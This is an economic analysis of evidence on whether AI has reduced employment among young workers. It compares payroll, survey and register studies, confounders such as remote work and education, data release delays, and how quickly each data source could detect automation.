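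Suppose an experienced worker is worth $100,000 to the firm, and a trainee's output exceeds the cost of pay and supervision by $5,000 a year. A quarter of trainees become experienced each year, and the interest and quit rates total 0.25. A trainee is then worth (5,000 + 0.25 × 100,000) ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = $60,000. If remote work reduces the yearly surplus to $3,000 and the share of trainees who become experienced each year to a fifth, that value falls to about $51,000. With equal recruitment costs, trainees' share of new hires in the model would drop from 37.5% to about 34%.

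Some evidence supports this mechanism. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback. CIO Dive reports research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which young workers' unemployment rose by a percentage point in jobs that people can do remotely, while older workers' unemployment in those jobs fell slightly.

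The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77. Regressions can separate the two only through occupations where they differ, such as therapists, who can work remotely but score fairly low on AI exposure, and bank tellers and receptionists, who score high but have to be on site.

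Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires, taken mostly from online profiles, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated the effect of each kind of exposure on the junior share of new hires, first separately and then together. The payroll researchers repeated the analysis on their own data. The table shows the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.

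| Data | AI alone | AI, with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online profiles, average for 2023–2025 | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Payroll records, 2025 | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

In the online profiles, most of the apparent effect of AI disappears after accounting for remote work, while in the payroll records, the effect of remote work disappears after accounting for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the contradiction to differences between the data sets, but the definition of "junior" also differs. The payroll analysis defines it by age, while the profile analysis uses a seniority label that the data company derives from job titles and work history. A 35-year-old starting a new career could count as junior in the profile data but not in the payroll data.

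When the payroll replication includes both kinds of exposure, its AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59 relative to 2019, which is statistically significant. AI cannot have caused that difference, so the 2025 estimate of −1.52 may include swings of a similar size unrelated to AI.

Lambert and Schindler have one piece of evidence that does not rely on exposure scores. Among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires and advertisements by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than other firms. They had no equivalent measure of which firms used AI, so they could not test remote work and AI as causes in the same way.

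Remote work does not fully explain the pattern in the payroll records, however. Among occupations that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI.

Remote work and AI may also have worked together to reduce young workers' jobs. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that software could handle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If so, some of the decline at remote firms could be an effect of AI, and a regression that assigns each cause a separate share of the decline would be misleading.

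### Education

Controlling for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap in the payroll records from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Whether this is evidence against AI as the cause depends on why education matters.

Education could be a confounder, a separate cause of the decline that happens to go along with exposure to AI. If the pandemic disrupted students' education and employers became more reluctant to hire new graduates, jobs that require a degree would lose young workers whether or not AI could do them. Since exposed occupations employ many graduates, this loss would look like an effect of AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates corrects for this, so in that case 9.1 would be the better estimate.

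AI could also affect jobs through education. If AI mainly replaces the codified knowledge that students learn, an occupation may be vulnerable because it hires graduates for that knowledge. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect, just as a study of smoking would understate the harm if it compared only people with equally healthy lungs. In that case, 17.9 would be the better estimate.

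Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. Frank and colleagues prefer the first interpretation because the graduates in their own data struggled to get well-paid jobs of all kinds.

The payroll data offer some support for both explanations. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment among young workers fell by similar amounts at different levels of AI exposure, which looks like a general problem for graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment among young workers rose overall but fell in the most exposed jobs, and a similar split appeared among workers up to age 30. A weak graduate market cannot easily explain this pattern.

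The regression cannot determine whether AI caused the decline, because there are few comparable occupations. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%. With all three controls, the estimated gap is 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. That interval includes both the original estimate and no effect.

### A general hiring slowdown

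Young workers may also have suffered simply because employers hired fewer people. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens make this case in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026). In a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, firms keep their staff but add few new ones, which makes it hard to find a first job.

A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages would still appear to target young workers, because people soon age out of a narrow young age group. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that a one-year freeze without layoffs could cut the number of 22-to-25-year-old workers by 25% and leave every older group the same size.

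Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. If AI were replacing trainees, advertisements for junior posts should have fallen further. But this result depends on how researchers identify a junior post. Iscenko and Curto Millet used the data supplier's labels, which the supplier infers from job titles and descriptions. Lambert and Schindler used the same supplier's data but looked at the years of experience employers asked for, and found that advertisements open to people with three years or less became relatively scarcer in exposed occupations.

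Rodgers and Kassens's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18-to-24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.24 percentage points, while the share of 25-to-64-year-olds with a job rose by 0.15 points. They related these changes to five factors, including the number of job openings and the demand for workers with AI skills. By their estimate, falling job openings mattered most, and demand for AI skills accounted for about 45% of the fall in young people's employment and a third of the rise in their unemployment.

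These shares do not measure displacement. The AI factor counts advertisements that ask for skills such as machine learning, and Rodgers and Kassens say that it does not capture whether firms use AI to automate jobs. If an insurer gave its trainees' work to a chatbot and advertised fewer posts, the loss would count under job openings. The job openings control, like the education control, could therefore contain part of the effect of AI.

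Employment among recent college graduates fell by 3.23 points, but the model's five factors together predict a fall of only about 1.1 points, because the model treats shrinking manufacturing employment as a benefit to graduates.

A general slowdown also does not explain why exposed jobs did worse than others, unless hiring slowed more in those jobs.

### Which explanations fit a gap that was still widening in mid-2026?

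The payroll shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The end of the pandemic boom does not predict this growth, because the boom had unwound by late 2022. Interest rates do not predict it well either, since they stopped rising in 2023 and later fell.

A widening gap is weaker evidence against earlier causes than it seems, because a lasting cut in hiring in 2022 would keep reducing the number of employed 22-to-25-year-olds until about 2026. An interest rate shock could explain this pattern only if hiring did not recover when rates fell.

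Remote work fits the decline in young workers' jobs better, because the shift to it has lasted. If remote work is the cause, the gap should widen for several years and then level off. Disrupted schooling could widen the gap for longer, because someone aged 22 in 2026 was 16 when the pandemic began, and younger people have yet to enter the labour market. If the cause is a general slowdown, the gap should widen for as long as hiring stays weak. Axios reported that US job openings rose by 731,000 in April 2026, mostly in professional and business services, but that hiring cooled. The slowdown explanation would be less plausible if hiring recovered in those industries and young people still did not get the jobs.

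If AI is the cause, the gap should also be widening, and probably at an increasing rate, because the models have improved quickly and more firms use them. So far there is no sign of acceleration. The shortfall grew by about 5.6 points a year up to July 2025 and by about 4.4 points a year after that, although the later period is only eleven months, which is short to judge by.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline is that, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. They point out that interest rates, remote work and education would not be expected to produce this pattern. This makes it hard to dismiss AI as a cause, but it does not show how much of the 19% decline is due to AI.

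The next two years should make it easier to tell the explanations apart. If the gap stops widening in 2027 while AI use keeps growing, the more likely cause is a one-time fall in hiring after 2022. If it keeps widening after hiring has recovered elsewhere, AI and disrupted schooling would be the main remaining explanations, though disrupted schooling should matter much less in jobs that do not require a degree.

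## Why do careful studies reach different answers?

Researchers who disagree about AI and jobs have often asked different questions. Exposure studies compare occupations and adoption studies compare employers, so one type can find a decline in jobs when the other does not.

Studies also differ in which workers they cover. The fall in young workers' jobs in the payroll study is compatible with the Yale Budget Lab's results for the whole workforce, because people aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford dashboard's sample in November 2022. In a June 2026 research note, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that a follow-up by the Yale team also found no relationship between exposure and total employment after allowing for underlying differences between exposed and less exposed occupations.

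### Exposed jobs and employers that use AI

An invented country has 200 young workers in exposed occupations. Half work at firms that use AI and half at firms that don't. The table shows two ways the exposed jobs could change while the number of young workers in less exposed occupations stays the same.

| | Firms using AI | Firms not using AI | All exposed jobs | Adoption comparison | Exposure comparison |
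|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm cuts | 100 → 90 | 100 → 90 | 200 → 180 | 0 | −10% |
| Jobs move between firms | 100 → 80 | 100 → 120 | 200 → 200 | −40 points | 0 |

If every firm cuts jobs in one occupation by 10%, a researcher who compares firms finds no effect, while a researcher who compares occupations finds a 10% decline. Both calculations are correct, but neither researcher can tell whether AI was the cause. Higher interest rates could have led all the firms to cut, but AI could also have caused the whole decline, because a comparison between firms leaves out any effect they all share (the "missing intercept").

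If jobs move from firms that use AI to firms that don't, the adoption comparison shows a gap of 40 points, because employment falls by 20% at the first group and rises by 20% at the second. The exposure comparison shows no effect, because the country has as many exposed jobs as before. This is still displacement, since the firms that use AI need fewer young workers.

Denmark seems to show some of both patterns. Humlum and Vestergaard's findings resemble the first row, because young workers' share of exposed jobs fell, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The Danish central bank's study of firms is closer to the second row, because firms that adopted AI fell behind their earlier trend while national employment barely moved. In a June presentation, Bonin and colleagues reported that employment had grown at firms that never adopted AI, and that young Danes' employment rate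 had not clearly diverged from that of other age groups.

Comparisons based on AI exposure can disagree with those based on adoption because people's use of AI does not closely follow what it can do. *Beyond Exposure*, a paper on why AI adoption differs between occupations, finds that exposure alone explains only 14% of the variation in observed adoption. The paper's own index explains almost 60%. It is based on whether AI is worth paying for, given what AI can do for its cost and what a worker can do for their pay.

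Suppose that AI can draft a standard letter for $12, including the cost of checking it. The same letter costs $60 of a lawyer's time or $10 of a clerk's. Both workers' letters are equally exposed to AI, but only the lawyer's employer saves money by using it. The two measures rank about 30% of workers very differently. The 60% figure may be somewhat too high, because the index infers the cost of using AI partly from where people already use it. Even so, exposure studies and adoption studies clearly compare different sets of workers.

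### Three results for firms that use AI

Researchers who do measure adoption also disagree. The table compares the three main studies.

| Study | Source of the adoption measure | Comparison group | Firm size | Last data | Result for adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Workers' reports that their employer encourages chatbot use | Workplaces in the same occupation that don't encourage it | No breakdown by size in the main results | December 2024 | No change; hours within 2% of the comparison group |
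| Bonin and colleagues, Denmark | Firms' answers to an official survey of IT use | Firms in the same industry that report no AI use, with each firm's earlier trend subtracted | At least 10 employees, about 60 on average (June version) | Late 2025 | 11% below trend; about 15% below at firms with under 100 full-time equivalents, on trend at larger ones |
| Kharazian and colleagues, United States | Firms' payments to AI suppliers | Firms that adopted later, at a similar level of spending | 27 staff on average for heavy spenders, 193 for light spenders | February 2026 | Headcount up 10.2% for heavy spenders, no significant change for light spenders |

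The results for small firms are the hardest to reconcile, because small adopters fell behind in Denmark and pulled ahead in the United States.

Part of the contrast is in the wording. The June presentation of the Danish study shows that employment grew at both adopters and non-adopters, so both studies may describe growing firms.

Whether a company seems to gain or lose from adopting AI can depend on how researchers treat its earlier growth. Suppose a small company grew by 9% a year before it adopted AI and by 7% a year afterwards, while similar companies without AI grew by 4% a year throughout. After adopting AI, it grew 2 points a year more slowly than its own earlier trend but 3 points a year faster than the similar companies.

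Kharazian and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing adopters with later adopters, but the heavy spenders' earlier growth matched that of the later adopters less closely.

The two samples also contain different kinds of firms. About 64% of the American heavy spenders were in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with 26% of firms that never adopted. Among all American adopters, 34% had venture capital backing, compared with under 10% of non-adopters. The employment gains were concentrated in information firms. A newly funded software start-up has more reason to keep hiring than a Danish accounting firm with a fixed list of clients.

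The light spenders are probably closer to the typical adopter, since they outnumber the heavy spenders by more than two to one. Their headcount didn't change, but their share of entry-level staff fell by about half a percentage point, from about 50%. That drop is small, though it is in the same direction as in the Danish firm study and the US payroll records. At the heavy spenders, the entry-level share rose by 1.1 points.

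These differences could explain much of the disagreement about small firms, but nobody has tested this. Kharazian and colleagues could do so by subtracting each firm's earlier trend, as the Danish team did, and checking whether the 10% gain remains. Until then, the two results for small adopters still conflict. The two Danish results on hiring also conflict, and different definitions of adoption may explain only part of that difference.

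*AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States, and assigned each European firm the AI adoption rate of similar American firms. This removes one source of bias, because a French company's plan to freeze hiring cannot affect how many American companies use AI. Adoption raised output per worker by 4%, with no loss of employment. However, the method resembles an exposure score because it predicts adoption from the kind of firm. Any other change that affected the same kinds of firm in both places could still influence the result.

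### Payroll records and the American Community Survey

Studies that ask the same question can also disagree because their data come from different sources. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their payroll results against the American Community Survey (ACS). For workers aged 22 to 25, they took employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and subtracted growth in the least exposed fifth. To match the survey's timing, they averaged the monthly payroll figures over each year.

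The gap was −0.132 in the payroll data from ADP and −0.022 in the ACS, and the survey's 95% interval excludes the payroll figure.

Part of the difference could arise because the survey includes people who are not on any company's payroll. The researchers therefore removed members of the armed forces, unpaid family workers, the self-employed and part-time staff. This barely changed the survey gap, which went from −0.022 to −0.019.

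They then split both sources by sector. In the table, each cell gives the ACS figure first and the ADP figure second.

| Sector | Share of workers aged 22–25 | Growth in least exposed fifth | Growth in most exposed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% / 34% | +13.3% / +17.0% | −8.0% / −6.1% | −0.213 / −0.231 |
| Goods-producing | 20% / 23% | −3.5% / +11.3% | +2.2% / +7.5% | +0.057 / −0.037 |
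| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% / 18% | −0.6% / +15.1% | −5.5% / +4.1% | −0.049 / −0.109 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% / 16% | −11.9% / +14.6% | +12.6% / +7.3% | +0.245 / −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% / 10% | +7.4% / +12.5% | +6.0% / +4.5% | −0.015 / −0.080 |

The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, the sector where AI should matter most. This agreement makes it unlikely that the decline there is peculiar to ADP's clients. The survey's interval is wide, from −0.353 to −0.072, but excludes zero.

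The ACS and the payroll data conflict in education, health and public administration. In the ACS, young workers in exposed jobs do much better than those in less exposed jobs, with an interval from +0.104 to +0.386, while in the payroll data they do somewhat worse.

ADP's sample has too many young workers in the sector with the steepest decline and too few in the sector where the sources conflict, but the sector mix explains only a little of the overall difference. The average of the five ADP gaps is about −0.126 when weighted by ADP's own sector shares and about −0.109 when weighted by the national shares. By the same rough calculation, almost two-thirds of the remaining difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration.

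The table also shows that the sources differ more on the comparison group than on the exposed jobs. In the ADP sample, employment in the least exposed fifth grew by between 11% and 17% in every sector, so its overall growth must lie in that range. In the ACS, employment in the least exposed fifth grew by only 0.1%. Subtracting the 13.2-point gap puts the change in ADP's most exposed fifth between a 2% fall and a 4% rise, which is similar to the 1.8% fall in the ACS.

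This matters for the payroll study's headline 19% shortfall, because about half of it is growth that happened in less exposed jobs and not in exposed ones. The ACS figures are not directly comparable with the 19%, which uses a broader comparison group and runs to June 2026. Still, at least until 2024, the ACS did not show the strong growth in less exposed jobs that the payroll data did.

The reason for the difference is unclear. A sample of surviving firms should overstate growth, but it should do so for exposed jobs too. Young people in low-exposure jobs may have moved from employers outside the sample to the large, established firms that dominate it, which would raise ADP's figure without raising the national one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that exposed jobs may have moved in the other direction, to firms outside the sample, and they warn against applying the size of their gap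 to the whole economy.

### How new weights changed the survey's totals

The ACS has its own problem. It surveys only a sample of people, so the Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent represents. The bureau sets the weights so that the survey's totals match its separate population estimates, known as population controls.

For the 2024 survey, the bureau substantially revised those controls, mainly because it had a better method for estimating net international migration. The revision had the largest effect on people other than the householder (the person in whose name a home is owned or rented). Among young workers, 73% of those in the least exposed fifth of occupations were not householders, compared with 62% in the most exposed fifth.

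Comparing growth in the weighted totals with growth in the number of respondents shows the effect. These figures are for full-time civilian employees aged 22 to 25.

| Change from 2022 to 2024 | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | +4.2% | −0.1% | −0.042 |
| Weighted total | +0.1% | −1.8% | −0.019 |
| Implied change in average weight | −3.9% | −1.7% | |

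The survey sample included more young people in low-exposure jobs in 2024 than in 2022, but each had a smaller survey weight. Weights fell more in the least exposed fifth than elsewhere, which reduced the comparison group's estimated growth and roughly halved the gap between it and more exposed jobs.

A change in weights distorts totals more than rates. If every weight fell by 4%, the estimated number of workers would fall by 4% without anyone losing a job, but the percentage of people in work would stay the same. The Census Bureau therefore advises users to compare percentages, averages and rates across these years where possible, instead of totals. This is a problem for Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because their main outcome is the change in a total. Percentages would not fully solve the problem, because the weights of the two exposure groups fell by different amounts.

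Counting respondents avoids the weights, but it is only a rough check, not a better estimate, because the count also depends on how many households the bureau contacts and which ones reply. The weights are meant to correct for both.

Using respondent counts still leaves most of the difference between the survey and payroll results unexplained. With these counts, the survey gap is −0.042, about 9 points smaller than the payroll gap. In education, health and public administration, using them changes growth in the least exposed fifth from −11.9% to +4.6% and shrinks the gap from +0.245 to +0.112. The payroll gap in that sector is −0.074, so the two sources still show gaps in opposite directions. Resolving this would take frequent records of everybody's employment, with age and occupation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as the ideal data set.

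### A checklist for reading a new study

- What does it measure? Check whether the researchers sorted jobs by exposure or employers by adoption, and whether the result is an actual fall or a shortfall against a trend or another group.
- For whom? A result for 22-to-25-year-olds, for firms with fewer than 100 staff or for one company's customers may not hold for anyone else.
- Until when? Look for the last month of data, which can be more than a year before publication, as in the Danish worker study.
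- Compared with whom? Find out whether the comparison group could also have been affected by AI, and whether its growth looks similar in another source.
- How large an effect could it have missed? Read the ends of the confidence interval, especially when the headline is "no effect". The monthly Current Population Survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and its employment estimates for groups this small often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next.

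## How long does each method take to report a change?

Between an employer's decision to use AI and a published finding that jobs have disappeared, five things have to happen:

1. Firms adopt AI and reorganise work around it.
2. Employment responds.
3. A survey, register or payroll file records the change.
4. The agency or company that holds the data releases them.
5. Enough data accumulate for researchers to tell the change from noise.

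Agencies can speed up only the recording and release of data. The other delays depend on employers and on how much employment fluctuates anyway.

### From adoption to a smaller workforce

The Danish firm survey gives the best evidence on how long employment takes to respond. The adopters' employment shortfall grew at a roughly steady rate and reached 6% after two years, so it would have been about 3% after one year, which is too small for most studies to detect even with perfect data.

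A firm that only cuts hiring can shrink no faster than its staff leave. If a company has 1,000 employees and 200 leave each year, a complete hiring freeze reduces its staff by 20% in a year. At the pace in the illustration below, 1% a month, its staff would fall by 11% in a year, so it would have to leave more than half of its vacancies unfilled. A firm that also lays people off can shrink faster.

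Most monthly sources count people at one point in the month. The CPS uses the week of the 12th, and Norway's register uses the week of the 16th. An American clerk who loses her job on 17 November still counts as employed in the November figures. Her job loss first appears in the December figures, which come out in January.

### Release schedules

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES News Release Dates* (2026), the monthly jobs report usually appears on the third Friday after the survey week ends. It combines the CPS with a survey of employers. The November 2026 report is scheduled for 4 December.

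| Source | Frequency | Release delay | Revisions | Age and occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll data (Stanford dashboard) | Monthly | About six weeks to two months | Sample of firms changes every month; occasional changes to coding | Both |
| CPS | Monthly | About three weeks | Seasonal adjustment yearly; new population totals, usually each January | Both, but few respondents per group |
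| Employer survey | Monthly | About three weeks | In each of the next two months, then a yearly correction | Neither |
| Weekly unemployment claims | Weekly | Five days | The following week; seasonal adjustment yearly | Neither in the weekly count |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Quarterly | About three quarters | Entire series, every quarter | Age only |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | Yearly | About nine months after the year ends | Rare, but population totals can change between years | Both |
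| Nordic registers | Monthly in Denmark and Norway | No common schedule; about four months in the fastest study | Employers can correct earlier reports | Both |
| Company surveys | Every two weeks (Census Bureau) or every six months (executives) | Weeks | Rare, but changes to questions break the series | Usually neither |

Weekly claims are the fastest source, but the weekly count does not show who lost which job. Some state claims records, such as California's, do include occupation. Among the US sources in the table, only the payroll records, the CPS and the ACS have both age and occupation, and the ACS is slow. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* examined the state's AI-exposed occupations in spring 2026 using ACS data that ended in 2024.

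The QWI tables can lag by more than the usual three quarters. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators* (2025), an announcement of the September 2025 release, listed national data through the third quarter of 2024, a year behind, and state data through the fourth. States submit their records separately, and a problem with one state's data can delay its figures or make the bureau skip them for several quarters. A researcher who wants the newest data may therefore have to leave some states out.

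The Census Bureau also reissues the whole history each quarter, and its *National QWI (NQWI) Data* page advises users not to combine releases. A researcher therefore cannot just add the new quarter to an old file, and last year's estimate may change with each release.

### How long studies have taken

Researchers add their own delay, because they have to obtain the data, link them and write up the results.

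| Study | Last data | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US payroll records | June 2026 | August 2026 | Six weeks |
| Hernæs and Kostøl, Norwegian register | February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Bonin and colleagues, Danish register and firm survey | Late 2025 | September 2026 | About 9 months |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish register and worker survey | December 2024 | March 2026 | About 15 months |
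| Tucker, US Census Bureau data | June 2025 | 2026 | At least 6 months |

Studies that use registry data are not always quick to report results. Facius and Iacono also studied young Norwegian workers, but their data ended in March 2025, and Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reported their findings in July 2026. By then, Hernæs and Kostøl had published results with data eleven months newer. Their monthly dashboard let them rerun the same calculation whenever new data arrived.

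Linking adoption data takes longer because someone has to run a survey first. Annual company accounts take even longer. In their June 2026 presentation, Bonin and colleagues had monthly employment data through 2025 but balance sheets only through 2024.

These delays matter more when employment is changing quickly. If a group were losing 1% of its jobs every month, it would have lost another 14% of them before a study with a 15-month delay came out.

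### How many months until a decline stands out from noise?

Suppose employment in a group starts to fall by 1% a month. A survey with 500 respondents in that group has a minimum detectable effect of about 22 log points when researchers compare single months. A 1% fall is 1.005 log points, so:

22 ÷ 1.005 ≈ 22 months

Payroll records have far more people in each group than surveys do. ADP's files contained roughly 170,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If chance variation in a headcount of that size were the only uncertainty, the smallest detectable change would be about 1%. With some extra noise, the records could detect a fall of 1–2%, which would take one or two months.

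This is much too optimistic because it applies only to whether the headcount in these files fell. It is harder to tell whether AI-exposed jobs are declining relative to others, and the published estimates of that are far less precise. The table shows the minimum detectable effect, estimated from the standard errors that the published results imply.

| Data and comparison | Minimum detectable effect (log points) | Months at 1% a month |
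|---|---|---|
| CPS, 500 respondents, chance error only | 22 | 22 |
| CPS, all exposed workers aged 22–25 (1,300 respondents), chance error only | 13 | 13 |
| Payroll records, chance error only | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Payroll records, most against least exposed fifth within the same firms | 9 | 9 |
| Payroll records, most against least exposed fifth, controlling for interest rates, remote work and education | 17 | 17 |

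With all three controls, the payroll estimate had a 95% interval about 22 points wide. Dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of 5.6 points, and multiplying that by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable shortfall of about 16 points, or 17 log points. Adding workers would hardly reduce this minimum, because the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between occupations. There are only several hundred occupations, and each grows or shrinks for reasons specific to it.

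Estimates from Norway's register can be slow to show a change, even though the register has no sampling error. For private-sector workers aged 21 to 30, Hernæs and Kostøl report a standard error of 2.2 log points for the difference between the most and least exposed fifths, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 6 log points. Their estimate is an average over the 40 months from November 2022 to February 2026, so a new 1% monthly decline would take about 28 months to lower it by that much.

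Seasonal swings also make a one-month fall in employment hard to interpret. Norwegian employment dips in winter and peaks in summer, and Hernæs and Kostøl used three years of data to estimate the usual pattern for each calendar month. If employers moved graduate hiring from June to September, employment of young workers would look unusually low all summer, although nobody had permanently lost a job.

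Other economic changes can produce swings as large as the effect researchers are looking for. Before ChatGPT existed, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI in Norway moved by 11 to 18 log points from peak to trough, depending on the age group. A decline of 1% a month would take 11 to 18 months to match those swings.

Waiting for more data does not remove the error caused by the selection of firms. ADP's long-standing clients may be losing young staff in exposed jobs faster than other employers are, and a larger sample of the same clients would only give a more precise estimate of that loss. The much smaller gap in the ACS is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

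The CPS has sampling error, and confounders and seasonal swings affect it too. Payroll records therefore still show a change sooner, but probably only by months. Comparing chance errors alone would overstate their advantage, putting it at a factor of ten or twenty.

The decline so far has also been slower than 1% a month. Fortune (2026) reported that the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers grew by roughly half a percentage point a month, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures imply closer to 0.4 points. At 3.8% a year, the rate the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports for young workers in the most exposed fifth, the survey with 500 respondents would take nearly six years to detect the decline.

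### Revisions to the employer survey

Figures published quickly can also be wrong at first. The monthly employer survey samples firms, and once a year BLS corrects the survey's March total using a near-complete count from unemployment insurance tax records, which is called a benchmark revision. The tax-based count takes up to six months after the end of a quarter to appear, according to BLS's user guidance.

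In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000 jobs. The final figure, in the Bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was 862,000, or 0.5%. Over the previous ten years, revisions had averaged 0.2% in either direction and never exceeded 0.3%.

BLS does not change its official series when it publishes the preliminary estimate, so an error that built up between April 2024 and March 2025 stayed in the figures until February 2026. The total employment figures cited in mid-2025 as evidence against widespread job losses were more than 800,000 too high.

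An error of that size could hide a sizeable job loss among young workers. If the 4.5 million Americans aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations lost 1% of their jobs every month, about 510,000 jobs would be gone after a year. The employer survey would not show whose jobs they were, because it does not record workers' age or occupation.

The latest revision looks much smaller. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) put the revision for March 2026 at −79,000 jobs, with the final figure due in February 2027. Revisions vary widely in size from year to year, so nobody can know beforehand how accurate the latest monthly totals are.

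Payroll research has no scheduled correction of this kind, but its results can also change. The August 2026 revision cut the estimated within-firm decline for the most exposed fifth from 13% to about 5%.

### The month the household survey lost

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and interviewers did no CPS fieldwork during the shutdown. Employers keep pay records, so BLS could collect October's job counts later, and it published them with November's. But it could not interview households after the fact, as former commissioner Erika McEntarfer explained in a post quoted in Wiseman's *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*.

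The shutdown also delayed data that interviewers had already collected. September's report came out on 20 November instead of 3 October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. August's unemployment rate therefore remained the newest official figure for almost seven weeks longer than scheduled.

The missing data for October 2025 made later comparisons less precise. The unemployment rate had to change by 0.21 percentage points to be statistically significant in September, and by 0.26 in November. The largest reason was that BLS had to compare November with September, and samples two months apart share fewer households than samples one month apart. BLS published no quarterly CPS estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, and its averages for the year cover eleven months.

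Researchers who follow the same people month to month, as Massenkoff and McCrory did to estimate hiring rates, could not compare September with October or October with November.

The CPS also asks extra questions about school and college enrolment every October. IPUMS, which prepares the survey's data for researchers, writes in *A Missing Piece* that it is confident nobody collected those answers in October 2025. Those answers would have helped show how many young people without jobs had gone back to college that autumn.

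## Would these methods give early warning of transformative automation?

Transformative automation means AI replacing human labour across much of the economy within a few years. It has never happened, so researchers cannot test whether any data source would give early warning. They can work out what each source would show, which depends mostly on whether employers stop hiring or start laying people off.

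### A gradual course and an abrupt one

If displacement is gradual, employers with AI-exposed jobs hire fewer replacements for people who leave. Job advertisements decline first, then the number of young workers falls, and layoffs come late, perhaps not until a recession. If displacement is abrupt, a new capability lets employers replace many workers with AI within months. For example, companies might close most of their call centres soon after the release of a model that could run one without supervision.

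The table gives the likely signals, deduced from how each source works.

| Source | Gradual course | Abrupt course |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Fall within weeks | Fall at about the same time as the layoffs |
| Monthly counts of hires | Fall within a month or two | Fall, while separations jump |
| Layoff notices | Little or nothing | Appear about 60 days before the jobs end, at larger employers |
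| New unemployment claims | Little change | Jump in the week of the layoffs |
| Payroll records | Young workers in exposed jobs fall behind, after a few months to two years | Employment falls at many ages in the next update |
| Household survey | No clear change for a year or more | Unemployment rises in the next monthly report |
| Registers and linked surveys | Identify the occupations and employers affected, months after payroll records | Identify them after the event |

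Job advertisements are the fastest source in the gradual course, but not very reliable. The National Labor Exchange, a database of online vacancies, updates daily, but Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18–22% of online listings were for jobs that companies never intended to fill. The official Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) counts hires each month, but samples only about 16,000 workplaces and does not record occupations.

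If the change were abrupt, everyone would notice the job losses within a month or two, but it would be harder to tell what caused them. The cause would matter because a central bank might respond to an ordinary recession by cutting interest rates, which would do much less to bring back jobs that AI now does.

Exposure studies could understate the effects of transformative automation because they compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which leaves out any loss that both groups share. If employment fell by 15% in the most exposed occupations and by 12% in the rest, the gap would be only 3 points, far smaller than the 19% shortfall already reported for young Americans. The more exposed group could even appear to do better if the new capability affected jobs that raters in 2023 considered safe.

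### A hiring freeze without layoffs

A company can lose a quarter of its staff in a year without laying anyone off. Suppose that 30% of workers leave each year, which is about 2.5% of the remaining staff each month, and that the company hires nobody. For every 100 original staff:

employment after 12 months = 100 × 0.975¹² ≈ 74

Employment is about 26% lower. If the company instead cuts its hiring by 20%, it takes on 2 people a month for every 100 original staff, down from 2.5:

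employment after 12 months = 80 + 20 × 0.975¹² ≈ 95

Employment is about 5% lower after a year and keeps falling towards 80, the level at which two people leave each month and two replace them.

| Time since the change | Complete freeze | Hiring cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7% lower | 1.5% lower |
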